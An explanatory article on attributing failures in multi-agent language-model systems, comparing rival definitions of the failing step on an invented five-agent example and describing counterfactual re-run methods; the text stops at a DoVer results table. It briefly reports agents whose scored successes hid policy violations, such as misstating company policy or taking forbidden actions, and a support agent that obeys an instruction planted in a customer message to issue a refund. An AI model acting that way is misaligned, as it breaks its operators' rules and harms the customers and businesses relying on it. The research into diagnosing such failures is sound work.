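# Evaluating chains of AI agent decisions when no single step is the point of failure

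## Agents, chains of decisions and how they are graded

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools and seeing the results. Companies use agents to repair software, answer research questions and handle refunds. A single job can take dozens of decisions, most of which depend on earlier ones. When a job fails, the cause is sometimes one plainly bad decision, but it can also be several decisions that each did part of the damage, so that no single one explains the result. Research on such failures draws on software debugging, where engineers trace a fault to a component, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and has to work out which of its actions led to them.

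### What happens in a run

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly describes them as systems that use a language model to reason through a problem, plan, use tools and carry out tasks. In each round of the loop, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then decides what to do next. If it calls a tool, such as a web search, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads in the next round. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

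*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in the notation of reinforcement learning. The state s_t is the whole history up to time t, including the instruction, the actions so far and their results. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each possible action given the state. The agent draws an action a_t from π(a_t | s_t), the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the history to form the next state. Because the state is the whole history, an early error or omission remains in what the agent reads later.

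A step is one decision by one agent, which can be a message, a plan, a tool call or an answer. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps and results in one run.

The same terms work for a team of agents with separate roles. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assume that exactly one agent acts at each time step, so a team's trajectory is still a single sequence of steps, each labelled with an agent's name. In real teams, several agents may act at once. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent makes a plan and creates several subagents, which search at the same time, and a citation agent then matches the claims in the finished report to sources. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's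 work on supply chains in 2025. No subagent had broken its instruction, but the instruction was too vague to divide the work.

The line between one agent and a team is also somewhat blurred. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns responsibility to "components", which can be separate agents or the planning and tool-use modules inside a single agent.

People investigating a failure usually have no access to the trajectory and work from a trace, the stored record of it. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for the company's agent platform, describes the trace of one short session, which had a main agent and two subagents and produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls within 97 seconds. Many of the fields, including an agent's instructions and a tool's result, appear only if the system recorded them. The traces of 184 failed runs collected by Zhang and colleagues,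 for example, include what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues re-examined these runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell from the outputs alone where the run had gone wrong.

### Grading the outcome and grading the process

The simplest way to grade a run is with an outcome check, which tests the final result and ignores how the agent reached it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the outcome from the agent's account of it. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader can be code, a person or another language model.

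There is a good argument for grading only what an agent produces. Agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee, and a grader that requires particular tool calls in a particular order will fail them. Anthropic therefore advises developers, in most cases, to grade the result rather than the path.

A chain of decisions can include bad steps and still reach a good result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured this on grade-school arithmetic problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained one model using only the correctness of final answers, and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Among the solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the model trained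 on answers and 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions.

Hidden faults in agents' work can be more serious than bad arithmetic. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline or retail service desk and the test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as misstating company policy to the customer or taking an action that the rules forbid. A language model, GPT-5, did most of the scoring, so the exact range depends on its judgement. Violations also differ in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, but the most common kind in that model's traces was writing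 to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol and may do no harm.

Process grading scores the individual steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (reasonable, but with little effect) or −1 (wrong or harmful). They included the 0 label because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to try things, and a search that finds nothing is not necessarily a mistake. Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

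Failed and successful runs both contained a mix of good and bad steps. On GAIA, a set of research questions that call for web browsing and other tools, 27.1% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 12.4% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that runs fail through an accumulation of local mistakes rather than one bad action. But their labelling rule weakens that inference, because a single early error can produce many bad labels. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

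Developers use both kinds of grading. The practitioner's guide *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* (hamel.dev) recommends first treating the agent as a black box and judging only whether it met the user's goal, then scoring individual steps once it is clear which workflows fail most often.

### Language models as judges

Reading traces by hand is slow, and LLM judges now do much of it. An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade or diagnose another system's output or trace. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to grade, C is whatever else the judge receives (a scoring guide, a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. LLM judges came into use because human graders are expensive and disagree with each other, while older automatic measures need a fixed reference and work poorly on free-form text.

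The definition also shows a weakness, since the verdict can depend only on x, C and the model's existing knowledge. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the effect of this limit with a simulated support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program then planted one fault in a copy of a run, for example by issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply could not distinguish runs with these faults from the matching faultless runs. It flagged both at the same rate, between 34% and 76% depending on the type of fault. When the same model was given the steps and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

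The gap is impressive, but a run with one planted fault is about the easiest case a judge could face. Even in these runs, the step-by-step judge mostly missed false promises in the reply itself. Mohammadi used four sentences as invented promises. The judge caught one of them every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

A newer design lets the judge gather evidence before deciding. The judge can open the files, query the database or run the code again, which helps when the decisive fact is missing from the trace.

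### A team gets the year wrong

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user asks a team of five agents whether a supplier's emissions for 2025 are under 50,000 tonnes. The true figure is 53,000, so the right answer is no.

1. The planner writes instructions for the others and omits the year.
2. The searcher opens the supplier's report for 2024.
3. The reader extracts the figure 48,000 without noting which year it belongs to.
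4. The checker compares the number with the page, finds that they match, and approves it.
5. The writer, which only formats, reports "under the limit".

Agents do make mistakes of this sort, though how often depends heavily on the task. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look up financial figures, attributed 29 of the 46 agent errors in its best-performing set-up to "period confusion", which covers mismatched year labels and mix-ups between full-year and quarterly figures. In the data that *FinVerify* (2026) analysed, wrong periods made up only 3 of 190 agent errors. One agent in that data compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Rerunning such a calculation does not expose the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

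An outcome check on the emissions run returns only "fail". If the 2024 figure had been 55,000, the run would have passed, because the same five steps, with the same omissions, would have produced the correct answer, "over the limit". A process grader would find fault with both runs, but would have to decide how much fault to assign to each step.

Each step can be scored by its success chance, which is the probability that the run succeeds if the agents continue from that step in their usual way. *TreeHCA* (2026) writes this as V(h) = P(R = 1 | h), where h is the history so far and R is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The values for the emissions run are as follows.

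| Point in the run | Success chance | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | |
| After 1: planner omits the year | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After 2: searcher opens the 2024 report | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| After 3: reader extracts 48,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| After 4: checker approves | 0 | 0.25 |
| After 5: writer reports "under the limit" | 0 | 0 |

At the start, about 80 in 100 runs on this question would end with the right answer. The missing year alone lowers that rate only slightly, because most searchers would open the newest report anyway. Once the 2024 report is open, the run succeeds only if a later agent notices the date. The reader misses it, which leaves the checker with the last chance to catch it. After the checker approves, only the writer remains, and it cannot change the content.

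A trace doesn't show these values, so they have to be estimated. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes the direct method, which is to stop a run at a given point, sample many complete continuations from there, and use their results to estimate the chance of success. Detecting a small drop takes many samples. With 100 continuations from each point, the difference between 0.35 and 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the reader's drop of 0.10 could easily be noise.

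Xi and colleagues describe a common but cruder method that scores an action 1 if any sampled continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. With ten continuations, the searcher's step would score 1 about 99% of the time, although most runs from that point fail.

An LLM judge is not an easy substitute, because its scores depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models whole runs from a simulated household and asked them about individual actions. When asked whether the task would succeed after the action, one model gave an average score of 0.63 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it gave averages of 0.66 and 0.30. A judge that has seen how the run ended can give every step the same answer to the first question, whereas the success chance is based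 only on what had happened up to that step.

Each drop is the chance of success before a step minus the chance after it. When the drops are added up, the values in between cancel, leaving the chance at the start minus the chance at the end, which is 0 in a failed run. Here the drops add up to the whole loss, 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.80. A drop doesn't exactly measure how bad a decision was, because it includes luck. For example, the searcher may have typed a sensible query and received the 2024 report as the top result.

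No step reaches 0.40, which would be half of the total. The searcher comes closest, but it worked from a plan that didn't include a year. The checker reduced the chance to zero, but the number it approved was on the page. Whoever has to repair this team needs to know where to begin, but rival definitions of the failing step identify different agents.

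## What it means to call one step the point of failure

Someone who asks where a run went wrong may want to know which mistake came first, which mistake, if corrected, would have saved the run, when the run became impossible to save, or which step did the most damage. These answers usually coincide when a run contains only one bad decision, but they differ in the emissions run. Papers on failure attribution, the task of naming the step and the agent responsible for a failed run, use all four ideas and sometimes give different ones the same name. In the formulas below, R(τ) = 1 if a trajectory τ succeeds and R(τ) = 0 if it fails, though the papers' notation varies.

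The first mistake is the simplest of these. If M is the set of steps at which an agent acted wrongly given what it could know at the time, the first mistake is min M. In the emissions run, this is step 1, where the planner left out the year. A person can find the first mistake by reading the trace, without guessing what would have happened otherwise. But the first mistake may hardly matter. In this run, it lowered the chance of success by only 0.10.

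### Correcting one mistake

Zhang and colleagues base their definition on a thought experiment. Take a failed trajectory τ with a mistake at step t. Keep everything before t, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and call the resulting trajectory τ[t]. The mistake is a decisive error if the change turns failure into success. When several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

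t* = min { t : R(τ) = 0 and R(τ[t]) = 1 }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. Later work, such as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), has kept the preference for the earliest error.

Whether a mistake is decisive depends on what happens after we correct it. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that every later agent also acts correctly. If the planner names the year, the searcher opens the 2025 report, the reader extracts 53,000, and the run succeeds. If we correct the reader instead, it notes that its figure is for 2024, and a team that makes no further mistakes goes back for the right report. Correcting the searcher or the checker also makes the run succeed, so all four mistakes are decisive.

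In any run, an agent may make a mistake while some sequence of actions could still lead to success. Replacing the mistake with the first action of that sequence, and having the later agents carry out the rest, would make the run succeed. Every mistake made while success was still possible is therefore decisive. As long as the task was solvable and no blameless action had already made success impossible, the earliest decisive error is the first mistake, and the test filters out nothing. If the planner had misspelt the supplier's name and the searcher had fixed it, even that harmless slip would be a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, since they introduce the idea by pointing out that not every mistake in a run leads to failure.

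The opposite reading leaves all the later steps as they were. *CORRECT* (2025) writes the modified trajectory as the original with one step swapped, and its formula doesn't provide for changes in later steps. This doesn't work for a chain of dependent decisions. If the planner names the year but the searcher still opens the 2024 report and the others repeat their old messages, the answer is still wrong. Only a change to the last message could flip the result, which would make the writer responsible for a number it only formatted. *CORRECT* also describes decisive errors as ones that make success impossible. This is a different property, and the planner's omission doesn't have it, because 70 in 100 runs would still succeed after it.

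*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more workable version. After correcting an action, it simulates the rest of the run afresh, leaving the agents' policies and the rule for whose turn it is unchanged. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction leads to success in that simulation.

Suppose someone corrects one step in the emissions run and the team then carries on as usual. The run succeeds 85 times in 100 if the planner names the year, 90 if the searcher opens the 2025 report, 75 if the reader notes that its figure is for 2024, and 80 if the checker rejects the figure. Agents rarely repeat a run exactly, so the result of a single simulation depends partly on chance. About 85 times in 100, the decisive step will be the planner's omission, and in most of the remaining cases it will be the searcher's choice of report. One could instead require a minimum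 chance of success after the correction, but the answer would then depend on the minimum chosen. At 0.80 the planner's step qualifies, while at 0.88 only the searcher's does.

There may also be no decisive step. This would happen if the 2025 report gave emissions in thousands of tonnes and these agents nearly always misread "53" as 53 tonnes. Correcting the planner or the searcher would lead the team to the right page, which it would then misread. Correcting the reader or the checker would send the team back to find the 2025 report, where it would make the same error. Xia and colleagues allow for such runs by defining the decisive step only when at least one step qualifies. On a literal reading of Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner would still be responsible, because agents who act correctly would not misread the units.

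Running the simulation would require an ideal replacement action, which nobody has, so Xia and colleagues instead ask an LLM judge to reason about what would have happened. They test the judge's answers partly on Who&When, the set of labelled failures that Zhang and colleagues built.

The people who labelled Who&When worked from a guideline that differs from the published formula. They were to choose the one agent that was directly responsible "in your mind", with some subjectivity allowed. If several agents had made mistakes, annotators were to pick the one with the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to pick one. The most serious mistake need not be the earliest, so on the emissions run an annotator following the guideline could reasonably choose the searcher, while the formula gives the planner. Bi, Gao and colleagues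 (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, nevertheless criticise the labels for typically marking the first potential mistake, even though capable agents may correct such mistakes later. It is therefore unclear which definition the labels follow.

### When recovery becomes impossible

Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Write τ≤t for the run up to and including step t, C(τ≤t) for the set of feasible continuations from there, and ⊕ for joining the two. The failure step is

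t* = min { t : R(τ≤t ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every τ′ in C(τ≤t) }

The point of failure can mean the point of no return, the step after which no continuation succeeds. In the emissions run, this is step 4, when the checker approves the figure. Some continuations still succeed after the reader's step.

Chen and colleagues explain their rule in terms of roles. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch inventions misses it. They attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run was recoverable until then. This reasoning has some merit, because the verifier's only purpose is to catch other agents' mistakes, and it failed to do so.

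However, the formula can select a step that the argument from roles gives no reason to blame. If the checker in the emissions run was told only to compare the number with the page, checking the year was not its responsibility. The formula still selects step 4, because some checkers would have noticed the date anyway. The formula also doesn't account for how likely a rescue was. If checkers caught this kind of error only once in 100 runs, the checker's approval would still be the point of no return, even though the run was almost certainly lost before then.

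*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains small web-browsing agents on corrected versions of their failed runs, interprets "feasible" very broadly, so that any sequence of actions counts as a feasible continuation if it fits within the remaining step limit. The paper proves that every failed run then has exactly one first fatal step, provided that the task was solvable at the start and the environment responds predictably. A failed run begins in a state from which success is possible and ends in one from which it is not, so some step must remove that possibility. No later step can restore it, because if success were possible from a later state, it would also have been possible from the earlier state that led there.

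Unlike the decisive error, the fatal step is guaranteed to be a single step, which is a real advantage. But it can be far from anything a developer would call the cause. An agent with a limit of 30 steps can spend most of them repeating itself and still, in principle, have time to finish. The fatal step is then the one after which too few steps remain.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* provides some evidence of how much a model's measured accuracy can depend on the definition of the point of failure. Its method uses a stronger model to read a failed run and name the first erroneous step. Two annotators independently marked the point of failure in 200 such runs. Compared with the strict fatal step, the step the model named was too early in 93% of runs and exact in the other 7%. When the point of failure was moved to the start of a loop that the agent never escaped, the same answers were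 early in about two-thirds of runs, exact in about a quarter and late in roughly 10%.

### Where the chance of success falls most

The fourth idea uses the success chance V directly. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop:

t* = arg max_t [ V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t) ]

where h_t is the history after step t. In the emissions run this is step 2, the searcher's. Dividing each drop by the starting chance of 0.80 gives each step's share of the loss: 12.5% for the planner, 44% for the searcher, 12.5% for the reader, 31% for the checker and nothing for the writer. A step that improves the odds has a negative share.

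Unlike a point of no return, this measure distinguishes a checker that wasted a good chance of rescue from one that had hardly any chance. It also depends on the other agents in the team. A more careful reader would recover from the wrong report more often, so the searcher's drop would be smaller even though the searcher had done the same thing. Shen and colleagues accept this dependence because they want to know where a particular agent lost a particular task.

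The step with the largest drop in success rate may not look like a mistake. Shen and colleagues tested coding agents on real software repairs by restarting them from many points in their own failed runs. In one run, the largest drop came at a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations from just before the search succeeded, while none of the 32 from just after it did. A judge reading the trace would probably miss such a step and mark the faulty edit that followed.

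Across 47 failed runs by their main agent, Shen and colleagues also located a statistical point of no return, defined as the first step after which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed at or below 0.15. It came a median of 6 steps after the largest drop in that chance. They then asked four LLM judges for the earliest erroneous step in each run. Of the 162 steps named, 67 came before the largest drop, 7 fell on it and 88 came after it, including 43 after the point of no return. The early answers are not necessarily wrong, because a first mistake can leave the chance of success unchanged, but the 43 after the point of no return are hard to defend under any definition of the point of failure.

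Restarting an agent hundreds of times is expensive, and Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, propose a cheaper relative of the same measure. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity called the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the average action in the same state. For a model that reinforcement learning has trained to the optimum, they prove that

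A(s, a) = β log [ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

where π* is the trained model, π_ref is the model before that training and β is a constant. An action that training made less likely gets a negative score, so the lowest-scoring step is a candidate for the point of failure. This requires no restarts, but it does require access to both versions of a model. Many of the runs in Who&When came from GPT-4o, whose probabilities Oh and colleagues could not use, so their scores there reflect what would be a poor move for a different model.

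### Definitions that allow for several faults

The definitions so far all end with one step. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, define a set of "failure-contributing" steps instead. A step belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

- The action is an error, given the user's question and the history so far. It contains a hallucination, makes an erroneous tool call or fails to handle a tool's error.
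- No later step corrects the error, and it contributes to the failure.

They drop the requirement that correcting the step alone would save the run, for two reasons. Failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound. Annotators also cannot check whether the requirement is met, because they have no ideal replacement action and cannot regenerate the run from the corrected step.

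On the emissions run, the natural result is the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. It leaves out the writer, who made no new error, and avoids an arbitrary choice among the others. But the listed types of error don't fit very well. Opening the 2024 report is an erroneous tool call, while the planner's omission is neither a hallucination nor a tool error, and the reader copied a number that was on the page. An annotator who applied the list strictly might return only step 2. "Contributes to the failure" is left undefined, so the annotator has to judge the difficult causal question. The set also doesn't show how much each step contributed.

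*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still identifies a single decisive error but allows for joint causes. If one error accounts for the failure, the decisive error is the one whose correction restores the right result. If several errors contribute and no single correction fully restores the right result, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. This fills the gap in Xia and colleagues' definition by identifying a decisive error even when no single correction is sufficient.

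With the invented figures above, no single correction makes success certain. Correcting the searcher helps most, at 90 in 100, so step 2 is the point of failure under the rule. If a correction only has to make success likely, all four mistakes qualify, and Wang and colleagues elsewhere prefer the earliest, which is the planner's. To test step i, their procedure corrects every candidate error up to and including i, leaves the later messages in place and has a language model simulate the result. This measures the combined effect of several repairs rather than the effect of repairing step i alone.

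Two other methods choose between candidate steps by how well each explains the failure. *DeFA* (2026) asks an LLM judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step and whether it would have made the run succeed. When several steps qualify, the judge compares how directly each one explains the failure. In the paper's example, an error spreads from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and *DeFA* selects step 16, as the benchmark's annotators had. Bi and colleagues choose the error whose later effects best explain the bad result, and note that their system could instead select the first failure or the point beyond recovery. Choosing by explanation is reasonable but leaves plenty of room for judgement, because the 2024 report explains why the number was wrong, while the checker's approval explains why it reached the user.

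### Whether to name one step

| Definition | Result for the emissions run |
|---|---|
| First mistake | Step 1, planner |
| Earliest decisive error, with all later steps made correct (Zhang and colleagues, read literally) | Step 1, planner |
| Earliest decisive error, with later steps simulated again (Xia and colleagues) | Usually step 1, sometimes step 2 |
| Point of no return (Chen and colleagues) | Step 4, checker |
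| Largest drop in success chance (Shen and colleagues) | Step 2, searcher |
| Failure-contributing steps (Yeh and colleagues) | Steps 1 to 4, or only step 2 if the list of errors is strict |
| Correction that reduces failure most (Wang and colleagues) | Step 2, searcher |

The reasons for naming one step are mainly practical. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a long trace has dozens of places to look. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluation should lead to improvement, so it should identify the component that needs work. Chen and colleagues likewise treat attribution as part of debugging, and Wang and colleagues call the decisive error the most actionable point for repair. Attributing each failure to a single agent or step also makes failures easy to count. If the searcher is blamed in 60 of 100 failed runs, that is useful to know even if a fair number of the individual labels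 are wrong.

Software that supervises agents may also need a single point at which to abandon a run and restart. On tasks that their main agent sometimes solved, Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting after the largest drop would raise the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.56, and restarting at the point of no return would raise it to 0.53. Restarting at the steps named by LLM judges would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. The comparison favors the measured points because it assumes that the supervisor never restarts a run that would have succeeded, whereas the judges also found "mistakes" in successful runs. Still, it suggests that identifying a single step can be useful even when that step isn't the whole cause of the failure.

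The objection is that the choice of definition determines the answer. In the emissions run, three of the five agents can be called "the" point of failure without any disagreement about what happened. The choice can also lead a developer to fix the wrong step. On the invented figures, making the planner always name the year would raise the success rate from 80 to 85 in 100, while making the searcher always open the right report would raise it to about 90, so repairing the first mistake would not help most. But the planner may need only one extra line in its instructions, while a reliable searcher may take weeks to build. None of the definitions accounts for how much work a repair takes.

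Different definitions seem to suit different jobs. A developer who wants to know whether the team's safeguards work needs the point of no return. For training on corrected runs, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* favours the earliest error, because naming a step too late leaves the fatal one in the training data, whereas naming a step too early only means rewriting a few harmless steps. A label is therefore of little use without its definition, and methods that use different definitions are hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues had to score their sets of steps on Who&When by whether each set contained the single labelled step. A method that looks for the largest drop would lose marks there whenever the annotators had chosen an earlier mistake.

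In some runs, no single step describes the failure well under any definition. Shen and colleagues call a failure "erosion" when the largest drop is less than half the total of all the drops. By that standard, 30 of their 47 failed runs were erosion, and so is the emissions run, where the searcher's share is 44%. They write that asking for the first mistake in such a run "forces a point onto a slope". Their own definition is also unreliable for such runs. In simulated repeats of the measurement, with an average of 276 restarts per run, they recovered the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

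## Testing a suspected step by changing it and running the chain again

Most definitions of the failing step depend on what would have happened if that step had gone differently. A trace records only what did happen, so anyone reading it has to guess at the alternative. Instead of guessing, an evaluator can restart the run from a chosen step, change or resample something there, and check whether the outcome changes.

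Suppose a developer suspects that the emissions run failed because the searcher opened the 2024 report. The test would go like this:

1. Restore everything as it stood just before the searcher acted, including the messages so far, the files and the state of the tools.
2. Make two sets of copies. In one set the searcher opens the 2024 report, as it originally did. In the other it opens the 2025 report.
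3. Let the agents carry on in their usual way in every copy.
4. Compare how often the two sets succeed.

In this invented example, 35 of 100 copies succeed with the 2024 report and 90 of 100 succeed with the 2025 report, so switching to the 2025 report raises the success rate by 55 percentage points. The developer needs many copies because about one run in three succeeds even with the wrong report, so a single success with the 2025 report would prove little.

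The copies with the 2024 report are the control. They are needed even though the original run used the same report, since that was only one run and the developer picked it because it failed.

### What to change

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a chain of random draws. Shah's software can make five kinds of change, each of which tests a different claim: it can redraw the agent's action at a chosen step, force a particular action, replace the tool's result, edit the earlier history, or swap in a different model from that step onwards.

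Redrawing lets the same agent decide again from the same state. It measures how much the outcome depended on chance in that decision, and the evaluator doesn't need to know what the right decision would have been. However, it can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the checker always approved figures that matched the page, redrawing its decision would never prevent the failure, and the step would seem to have no influence.

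Substituting a correct action avoids this problem, but someone has to supply that action. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, which is given the failed run, any error messages and the true answer. The model proposes a small correction to one step, with instructions not to give away the whole solution. The program tries this on each step in order, stops at the first correction that makes the run succeed, and labels that step the decisive error.

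The third option is to edit what the agent saw. The developer could keep the searcher's query and make the search tool return the 2025 report. If the run then usually succeeds, the query was probably fine and the search just happened not to return the report. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes subtler edits, such as keeping a statement word for word but changing who appears to have made it. In one experiment it cites, moving a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or memory raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

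An edit to the history can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If the searcher had saved the 2024 report in a shared folder, rewriting its message to mention the 2025 report would leave the 2024 report in the folder. Similarly, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies in a conversation, then gives the model the user's later messages as recorded. This keeps the user's side constant, but a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

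### Why early steps look influential

Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it. Shah identifies this as the main difficulty with the method, and the emissions run shows how misleading it can be. The table gives the chance of success under three kinds of re-run.

| Step | Step redrawn | Original step kept, later steps redrawn | Step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
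| 2. Searcher | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 3. Reader | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4. Checker | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5. Writer | 0 | 0 | No mistake to correct |

Redrawing the planner's step means running the whole job again, and the new runs succeed 80 times in 100. The planner's omission of the year lowered the success rate by only 0.10, but comparing the new runs with the original failure makes the planner seem to account for the entire loss of 0.80. The other 0.70 comes from giving the searcher, the reader and the checker another chance. If the run had opened with a harmless greeting, redrawing the greeting would have had the same apparent effect of 0.80.

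Shah's answer is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step where redrawing has a detectable effect, regardless of its size. An effect is detectable if its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the results, excludes zero. In the emissions run the rule picks step 4, because redrawing the checker's decision prevents failure in a quarter of runs and redrawing the writer's prevents it in none.

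The rule works well when a late action carries out an earlier decision. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a customer message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to comply, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but redrawing it produces the same call again. Redrawing the decision can avoid the refund, so the rule picks the decision. Shah tested the rule on small artificial chains where the cause of failure was known, so there is little evidence yet of how it performs on real agents.

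In the emissions run, the rule is essentially an experimental version of the point of no return, and it has the same weakness, because it picks the checker although the searcher did more damage. The same re-runs can also show the size of the drop at each step, which is the difference between that step's value in the "redrawn" column and the next step's value.

With few re-runs, the rule can also miss the right step. There is about a 6% chance (0.75^10) that ten re-runs from step 4 will all fail, and the checker's decision will then appear to have had no effect. The risk of missing the step is higher than that, because the interval has to exclude zero and one success in ten isn't enough. Shah computes the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed results many times. In the usual 95% version, at least four of the ten re-runs have to succeed, and from step 4 that happens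 only 22% of the time. The rule would pick the searcher or the reader more often, each in just under 40% of cases. With 40 re-runs per step, the checker would pass the test more than 99% of the time.

Substituting correct actions doesn't remove the problem, because the later steps are still sampled again. On the emissions run, *AgenTracer*'s procedure would usually blame the planner. But if the "correction" only reworded the planner's instructions and still left out the year, the run would succeed 70 times in 100 anyway, and the procedure would again blame the planner. The middle column of the table is therefore the right control for a correction. Measured against it, naming the year adds 0.15, opening the right report adds 0.55, noting the year of the figure adds 0.50, and rejecting the figure adds 0.80. Late corrections now look the most effective, because by that stage the run is very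 likely to fail without them. The comparison shows whether a mistake mattered, but it isn't a fair way to rank mistakes made at different points.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) generates three corrections for each step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. On the emissions run, three useless rewordings of the planner's instructions would produce at least one success 97% of the time if the later agents acted afresh after each one. *CausalFlow* re-executed the changed steps on only one of its four benchmarks, a set of programming problems. On the others, a model predicted the outcome, so those results don't show what the agents would have done.

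*AgenTracer* also does the reverse. It damages one step of a successful run and, if the new run fails, labels that step the decisive error. The label is supposed to be correct by construction, but a team of agents that fails in 20 of 100 ordinary runs will sometimes fail after a harmless change too, so the label can be wrong.

### DoVer: testing a guess about a failed run

Testing every step would take many reruns, so *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model guess what went wrong and then tests only that guess. The main experiments used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator makes plans and gives instructions to other agents, including one that browses the web. Magentic-One failed 78 of 102 research tasks, and a team of agents built in another framework failed 214 of 2,400 mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues had to collect these failures themselves because published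 traces didn't contain enough information to restart a run.

A failed run often contains several attempts at the task, because the orchestrator writes a new plan when one doesn't work. *DoVer* splits the run at these points into "trials", each made up of a plan and the steps that carry it out. In one run with four trials, the browsing agent looked for a page by scrolling in the first trial and using a calendar in the second, and the two approaches could fail for different reasons.

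For each trial, a model names a suspect step and explains why it may have caused the failure. To test that explanation, it edits either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction to another agent. The software returns the system to its state before the suspect step, applies the edit and lets the system continue. Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times.

They counted a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeeded. If fewer succeeded but the agents had carried out the edit in at least two re-runs, the hypothesis was partly confirmed if those re-runs got more than 20% further through a list of milestones, and refuted if they didn't. All other hypotheses were undecided. A language model judged both the milestones and whether the agents had carried out the edit.

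| Tasks | Trials tested | Re-runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

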